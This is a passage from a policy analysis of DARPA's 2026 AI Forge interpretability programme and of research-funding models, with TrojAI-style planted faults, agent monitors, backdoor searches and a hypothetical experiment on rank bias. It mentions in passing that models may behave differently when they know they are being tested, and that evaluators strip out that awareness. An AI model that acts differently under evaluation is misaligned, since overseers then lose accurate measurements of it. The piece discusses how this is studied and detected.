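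DARPA also restricts who can lead and join teams. Principal investigators and their deputies must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories cannot take part. Companies can join a university's team with Riverside Research's approval but cannot lead one, whereas Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics led teams in the XAI programme.

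The 129 participating institutions listed by GovSignals include all seven universities that led XAI teams, along with Purdue, whose group did well in TrojAI, and Northeastern, which runs NDIF. Joining the forum commits a university to very little, so the list mainly shows that DARPA can again choose from people with a record in the subject. The programme also interested people concerned with AI alignment. Some of them reposted Marge's letter to universities on the website LessWrong, as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, hoping the programme would help get alignment research used in government and the military.

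The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, so the evidence shows only what the agency asked for.

### Five challenges without pass marks

In 2016 DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable". It now uses "interpretability", but defines it broadly as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. This definition covers both explanations for users and research on a model's internals. DARPA's stated aim is "operational interpretability", meaning methods that work in real missions and suit particular users.

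The other two research areas are AI control, which aims to make systems reliably do what people intend, and adversarial robustness, which aims to keep them working under attack.

DARPA writes that researchers must measure interpretability methods with rigorous benchmarks relevant to military missions, but it supplies no such benchmark or minimum score for the five interpretability challenges. The tests below therefore illustrate what a team might have to show.

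DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and asks for testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. Suppose a model flags vehicles in aerial photographs as military, and a team claims that a group of internal features that responds to camouflage netting causes many of the flags. The team could take 100 new photographs that the model has flagged and predict which flags will disappear when it switches those features off. If it predicts that 30 will disappear, and 27 of those do, along with only 2 of the other 70, the claim has passed a hard test. The evaluator should also ask someone who has seen only the photographs and the model's answers to make the same predictions, because if that person does equally well, looking inside the model added little.

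This challenge is closest to the work of Bau's group. DARPA also hopes the same methods could extract new scientific concepts from models trained on scientific data.

Some AI systems fail late in a long series of steps because of something that happened much earlier. DARPA wants tools that can find the cause without access to the model's internals. In a hypothetical case, an agent that manages supplies orders the wrong fuel at step 200 because it read a mislabelled document at step 40. A successful tool would identify the document. To check the result, an evaluator could rerun the agent 20 times with the wrong label and 20 times with the correct one. If the agent makes the mistake in 18 runs with the wrong label and only 1 with the correct one, the tool has probably found the cause.

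LIME and RISE use the same basic idea of changing the input and watching the output, but they explain one decision at a time. In a run of 200 steps, the fault could lie in any single step or in any of 19,900 pairs of steps. Testing every pair 20 times would take 398,000 runs, so a useful tool has to narrow the search. DARPA asks for testable attributions and reliable records of what the system did, but not for a particular success rate.

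Experts can't examine every model by hand, so DARPA wants systems that produce explanations automatically, for different kinds of users and for text, images, sound and other sensor data. It warns that automation could create "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and it requires continuous verification of the explanations.

This is a marked change from 2016, when DARPA suggested using story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning and had no separate measure of faithfulness. The warning is hard to address with user ratings alone. A good test would mix true explanations with plausible false ones and measure how often the verifier rejects each kind. A verifier that rejects 95 per cent of the false explanations is of little use if it also rejects half of the true ones. DARPA lets the researchers choose both the method of verification and the acceptable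 error rate.

An AI agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory in a loop. DARPA wants operators to be able to work out why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, and suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" that identify common kinds of failure or trace them to a particular part of training. When a monitor detects that an agent has gone off course, the tools should produce testable hypotheses about why.

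Evaluators could test this with an approach modelled on TrojAI, planting a fault in the plan, memory, tools or training of each of many agents and asking teams to say where it is. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. To pass, a method would have to locate the fault, whereas TrojAI's detectors only had to detect one. It might still not give an operator a usable reason for what the agent did. DARPA does not describe such a test in the report.

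**Checking science done by AI.** The last challenge is to evaluate AI systems that do research beyond the ability of human experts. Some results, such as code and proofs, can be checked fairly directly, but checking a causal explanation in biology may depend on judgement or on experiments that take years. DARPA wants packages of evidence that others can trace and reproduce, and ways to test whether the evaluators are reliable. For example, a team could plant known errors in AI-written results and count how many its evaluators find.

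This is strange to classify as interpretability, because a person can confirm that an AI system's experiment works without learning anything about how the system produced it.

### The first revision

DARPA planned to revise its challenges every six months, and it seems to have finished the first revision by October 2026. The new list has nine challenges instead of 15, in four areas instead of three, according to GovSignals. The number of interpretability challenges fell from five to two: predicting failures as they emerge, and establishing what caused them.

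Part of this cut is only relabelling, because DARPA moved the checking of AI-made science to a new area called AI Assurance. But four other challenges became two, and automated explanation and agents no longer have their own headings under interpretability. The remaining goal is to detect a failure early enough to act, then find its cause and correct it. This goal suits an engineer or investigator better than the intelligence analyst of 2016, whose system might be working normally.

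The revision may reflect the proposals, new advances in AI or the agencies' preferences. It can't reflect the first projects' findings, since those projects run for 12 months. Universities that lost in the first round may resubmit only if their ideas fit the new list. A team that had proposed automated explanations for several kinds of user would now have to present its work as a way to predict failures or establish their causes.

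A short cycle lets DARPA respond quickly in a field that changes every few months, but it is poorly suited to slower research. Under AI Forge, the five years of work that led Bau's group to ROME would have needed several separate awards, and the list of challenges would have changed about ten times in that period.

### From explaining a decision to auditing a system

| | Explainable AI call, 2016 | AI Forge's first interpretability challenges, 2026 |
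|---|---|---|
| User | An analyst or operator who depends on an AI system | Operators who oversee and audit a system, and scientists who want to learn from one |
| Object of study | Models that classify events or control simulated vehicles | Large general models, and agents that act over many steps |
| Evidence | Users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust | Testable claims about causes, and verified explanations |
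| Test problems | Chosen by teams at first, then set by an evaluator | Not yet specified |
| Length | Four years | Up to one year |
| AI companies | Could apply for funding | Help set the challenges and advise; universities lead the projects |

The biggest change is that DARPA now wants evidence of whether claims about a system are true, rather than whether explanations help people. The new report still mentions operators throughout, and one aim is for them to predict what a model will do, but the interpretability challenges no longer require an interface or a user trial.

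The new wording may reflect what DARPA learned from the weaker trials in its own programme. But researchers across the field had become more worried about unfaithful explanations by 2026, so it could equally have come from them.

DARPA risks overcorrecting. A true causal claim can still be useless to an operator with 30 seconds to decide, and Oregon State found that people given the most explanation sometimes made the worst predictions. DARPA mentions explanations tailored to different users, but a team could meet most of the other requirements without finding out whether anybody understands its results.

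### Who wrote the questions

DARPA drew up the first challenges from a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials, including some from NSF and NIST. DARPA describes the challenges as a consensus among the attendees. In its accounts, it does not name the companies or mention any universities at the workshop, although universities are to do the research. CHIST-ERA, by contrast, had invited researchers to help define its 2019 call on explainable machine learning.

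The White House had named the three broad subjects six months earlier, so any influence the companies had would have been on the questions within each subject. One of these, how to trace failures without access to a model's internals, suits companies because it lets them keep their models closed. But it also suits a government that buys closed models and needs to investigate when they fail, so it isn't possible to tell from the wording alone whose idea it was. Notes from the workshop, or a draft from before it, would be much better evidence.

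Companies also have a continuing role. Marge's slides show them as a scientific advisory board and list model credits and computing among the resources for projects. In return, they apparently get access to intellectual property, early software and a pool of talent. According to DARPA's web page, they can also gain credibility in national security and help shape how people verify future AI systems.

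DARPA warned universities in its request for information that company representatives might later read their responses. The responses were not funding proposals, but they described each university's expertise and interests. NSF had been stricter with Amazon in the Fairness in AI programme.

This arrangement is useful because universities cannot afford to build frontier models and need companies' help to study them. However, DARPA promises access to frontier models without promising access to their activations. Access through a model's ordinary interface, as with the Alignment Project's API credits, would be enough for a team tracing failures from outside, but not for one studying internal causes.

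The terms covering results are unusually open. Universities that could not accept shared intellectual property were told not to respond, and DARPA prefers permissive open-source licences. Companies and anyone else can therefore build the results into their products, and outsiders can check whether the methods work.

### A weakened partner

CAISI would be a natural choice to turn DARPA's general demands into tests, but it receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. That would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first round's limit. The government also hired and fired a CAISI director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also its acting director.

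The division is also now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let politics or the technology industry influence the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

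In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still publishes guidance, and NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and looking for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. Interpretability is not listed, but interpretability tools could help in the search for backdoors, and NIST spent years scoring such tools during TrojAI.

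Marge's slides include shared infrastructure for testing and evaluation, so AI Forge may still get a common test. Until it does, the main check on a finished project is a demonstration to the governing council. The team chooses what to show, so a fluent but unfaithful explanation could do very well.

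## Milestone-driven and investigator-initiated funding compared

Officials set the goals in milestone-driven programmes such as XAI and TrojAI, while scientists choose their own questions under investigator-initiated funding, such as NSF's core grants and the European Research Council's grant for LORE. Economists have studied several differences between the two, mostly in medicine and small technology companies.

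### The case for milestones

A contract can require researchers who study neurons in AI models and researchers who design displays for operators to build one system together, as DARPA's contract did for PARC's drone explainer. Otherwise, the two groups can publish for years without meeting.

Milestones also force researchers to compare their methods. They can usually choose the data on which they test their own methods, and few have much reason to test them again on data where they might perform poorly. TrojAI's leaderboard instead tested every team's method on the same hidden models.

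A manager can also stop work that fails and spend the money elsewhere, as DARPA has a reputation for doing. NSF can withhold money from a grantee who doesn't submit a report, but that power is of little use when a failing project submits its reports on time.

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued in 2019 that DARPA's model suits research with a practical mission on young technologies that the existing innovation system serves badly. Interpretability is a young field, and governments have given it a mission. It is less clear whether the existing system serves it badly, since AI companies already pay for much of the research.

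### The case for open grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH awarded the grant but strongly recommended dropping the third project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. It worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

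The reviewers were wrong, but the grant was flexible enough that their mistake did not matter. A manager who received monthly reports would have noticed the switch long before it produced results. Officials can also fail to foresee the important question. The European Commission's 2021 call on trustworthy AI, issued about a year before ChatGPT came out, did not mention large generative models.

Stories like Capecchi's are weak evidence, because scientists who ignore good advice and get nowhere rarely end up in papers about funding.

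### Long support that tolerates failure

The Capecchi story comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which compares two ways of funding American biomedical scientists. NIH's standard R01 grant pays for a particular project, typically for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation, funds people rather than particular projects. It usually appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time, and keeps paying for two years if it doesn't renew their appointment.

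HHMI picks exceptional scientists, so a simple comparison would be weak evidence about its methods. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI's choices, and looked at how each group's output changed over time.

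By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI scientists also produced about 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. The extra flops are hard to explain if HHMI merely picked future stars, and suggest that its scientists took more risks. HHMI scientists' output began to diverge from the comparison group's only four or five years after the appointment.

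HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets and detailed feedback. Per dollar, its scientists published no more than the others. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI had chosen scientists who were about to branch out anyway. They also warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional scientists.

This study also offers only limited support for open grants, because the R01 grants in the comparison were themselves investigator-initiated. It therefore concerns patience and tolerance of failure, not who chooses the question. A university grant with a short term and a strict renewal panel could discourage exploration about as much as a contract does.

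Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give some reason to think that peer review panels penalize risky research. They examined 103,164 funding cycles of R01 and similar grants between 1980 and 2015. On all four of their measures of risk, grants in the riskiest tenth won renewal less often than those in the safest tenth. The gap was 11.1 percentage points for research that disrupted existing knowledge and 6.9 points for scientists who moved away from their own earlier work. Novel research won renewal more often, so the panels did not simply dislike new topics.

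The study is observational, so it cannot prove that risk caused the refusals to renew, and some refusals may have been justified. But an interpretability group that switches from image classifiers to language models halfway through a grant is making the kind of change that was associated with lower renewal rates.

Making grants longer may not be enough to change this. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) surveyed academics nationally about how a hypothetical grant, with its size and length varied at random, would affect their research. Only tenured professors said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks, and the effects on research strategy were small overall. The paper concludes that a grant's design affects who applies more than what they then do. People may be poor at predicting their own behaviour, but HHMI also changed several things at once, including the feedback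 and the penalty for failure, so length alone may do little.

### What it costs to move a scientist

An official who chooses the question has to find someone willing to work on it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the price from scientists' responses to NIH's targeted calls. A simplified version of the model is:

P(apply) = α + σ · similarity + φ · money + δ · rivals

Similarity is how closely the call resembles the scientist's past work, money is what the call offers, and rivals is the number of other applicants the scientist expects. The remaining letters are numbers that Myers estimated from the data. The formula has to include rivals because a large budget attracts more applicants, and the expected competition discourages scientists from applying. Without that term, scientists would seem to care less about money than they do. Comparing σ with φ shows how much extra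 money makes up for a less familiar topic.

Scientists need a large increase in funding to change direction. Myers (2024), in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 per cent more expected funding changes the similarity of the topic by about 1 per cent. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost of a "qualitatively small" change of direction as a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on whether scientists applied as being at the 80th percentile.

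Myers also found that targeted calls attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than cover the extra cost, and that winners' changes of direction persisted. The Research on Research Institute found no lasting shift among Norwegian and Swiss grantees, so the evidence on persistence conflicts. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* raises the concern that research outside a team's familiar area may have less impact.

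I expect changing topics to be easier in AI than in medicine, where studying a new disease can require new animals, equipment and approvals. An interpretability researcher can download a different open-weight model in an afternoon. But learning to run a good trial with military analysts is much more like taking up a new disease in medicine.

### Open and specific calls at the US Air Force

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly testing whether the funder or the applicant should choose the research question. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side in its small-business research programme. Conventional calls named the product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, while open calls let firms propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

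In both, three evaluators scored each proposal and the Air Force funded those above a cut-off. Howell and colleagues compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, because the two groups should have been similar apart from the award. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that had not won such an award before.

| Change in a firm's chances after winning | Open call | Conventional call |
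|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No positive effect |
| Patent | Up 8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another award from the same programme | No effect | Up |

Open calls attracted younger firms, but this does not seem to explain the result, because firms that had previously applied to conventional calls also benefited from open ones. Conventional awards did lead to more patenting when the topic was less specific. Howell and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. *Defense Innovation* (2026), a working paper, cites a National Academy review that found open topics also widened participation.

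DARPA's 2016 call left teams free to choose their methods, so the failure of conventional calls is weak evidence against it. The benefits of the open calls also came partly from firms adapting commercial products and showing investors that the military might buy them. University groups studying the inside of language models usually can't benefit in this way because they have no product to sell.

Stable funding may matter as much as the conditions attached to it. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied the US military's withdrawal from university research in the 1970s, which was followed by declines in university scientists, new PhDs and research output. Early-career scientists with defence funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Interpretability researchers could also move to industry if public funding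 stopped, since AI companies already employ many of them.

### What carries over to interpretability

These studies count papers, citations, patents and contracts. A highly cited interpretability method may still give unfaithful explanations, as some saliency methods did. Even a perfect replication of the HHMI study therefore could not show which style of funding produces better understanding of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* argues more broadly that evaluators rarely establish rigorously what would have happened without a given funding decision.

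The lack of an agreed measure weakens milestone-driven funding more than open grants, because a manager can stop a failing project only if the failure is visible. TrojAI's evaluators could see when a method failed because they had planted the triggers. When a team claims to have found how a model reasons about medicine, there is no known answer to check the claim against, and a manager who insists on a number may cancel the better project. Peer reviewers have no known answer either, but they don't have to reduce their judgement to a score.

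Methods become outdated quickly, which is a problem for both kinds of funding. A four-year contract can commit a team to test problems that look dated before the contract ends, though a manager can rewrite the tasks, and TrojAI did add language models. A scientist with an open grant can change plans without asking permission, but the renewal panel may dislike the change. Yearly awards like AI Forge's keep the questions current, but they end years before HHMI's scientists pulled ahead. That delay could be shorter in AI, where experiments are faster than in most of biology.

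Under both funding styles, researchers depend on companies for access to closed models, whose activations nobody outside the company can read. Freedom to choose a question is less useful if the question concerns such a model. NDIF helps only with open models. Large programmes have an advantage that the economic studies don't measure. An agency can negotiate access once for all its teams, whereas a single professor has little to offer a company in return. The agency may have to give the company some influence over the research questions, as DARPA did with AI Forge.

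### One experiment under three kinds of funding

Suppose an air force uses a language model to sort maintenance reports into urgent and routine. A laboratory suspects that the writer's rank influences the model. It takes 1,000 reports and makes two copies of each, identical except that a chief engineer signs one and an apprentice signs the other. The model marks 40 per cent of the chief engineer's copies as urgent and 30 per cent of the apprentice's.

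This shows that the signature matters, but not that an internal concept of rank carries the effect. The laboratory finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the two sets of copies, and removes it as the model runs:

a′ = a − (a · r) r

Here a is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to length 1. If a is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), because only the part of a that points along r is removed. If the gap then shrinks from 10 points to 2, the share of the effect that depends on this direction is (10 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.8.

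Two checks are essential. Removing random directions should leave the gap near 10. The model should also still sort reports with known answers correctly, because a broken model that labeled every report routine would also show no gap.

The table shows what the laboratory would face under terms like those of DARPA's 2016 call, an NSF core grant and AISI's Alignment Project. The specific tasks are invented.

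| | Four-year defence contract | Open university grant | Safety-institute grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to propose | A test problem, a model, an interface for maintenance officers and a plan for user trials | A question about how models represent rank, a method, and benefits to society such as a new course | A safety problem, such as whether hidden concepts make a model behave differently in tests |
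| What to deliver | Monthly reports, a demonstration after 18 months, and documented software at the end | Yearly reports, a public summary and, normally, papers | Agreed milestones, then papers, code or a prototype |
| What to prove | That officers who see the explanation overrule more of the model's mistakes than officers who don't | Whatever the laboratory said would count as success, and enough to convince reviewers next time | That the work met its milestones and has a route to practical use |

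The core experiment could be the same in all three, but differences would appear when something unexpected happened. For example, after ten months the laboratory might find that the model rebuilds the concept of rank in later layers from clues in the writing style, and that the gap returns.

With a demonstration due in eight months, the contract team would be tempted to remove the concept from every later layer too and check only that the tool works. The officers would get their software sooner, but nobody would find out how the model restores the concept. A team with the open grant could stop working on maintenance reports and spend three years studying the repair, which might be the more important discovery or might produce nothing useful. AISI would probably also be interested in the repair, since an evaluator who removes a model's awareness of being tested needs to know whether it comes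 back. The team could raise this in its monthly call and ask to change the milestones.

Suppose the removal fails and the gap stays at 9 points. A defence manager who has a better method from another team could reasonably move the money to that team. The university team could publish the failure and look for the cause elsewhere in the model. Under the safety grant, much would depend on how the milestone was worded. A team could meet "run the removal test on five models" even with a negative result, unlike "show that the concept causes the answers". Any laboratory that accepts milestones for this kind of science should try to get the first wording, because the second gives it a reason to keep adjusting the experiment until it produces the required result.

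Of the three, only the contract would routinely pay for a proper trial with maintenance officers. An open grant is therefore a poor way for the air force to find out whether its officers make better decisions.

### Mixed models

Some funders set a theme and let scientists choose the questions within it. The National Natural Science Foundation of China does this in a major research plan on explainable and general next-generation AI methods, which covers the basic principles of deep learning and the use of AI in science. Such plans usually support small exploratory projects alongside larger ones, and later fund projects that combine the most promising results.

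NSF, by contrast, has added milestones. Its X-Labs initiative, which began in May 2026, is to invest $1.5 billion over the next decade in independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. NSF pays the teams as they reach milestones towards solving a specific scientific problem, but says it wants them to be free to test ideas and adapt.

In September 2026 NSF added its last topics for the year: AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None of the titles mentions interpretability. A team building AI for robots or laboratory equipment might need to find out why its system fails, but it would do so to make the machine work.
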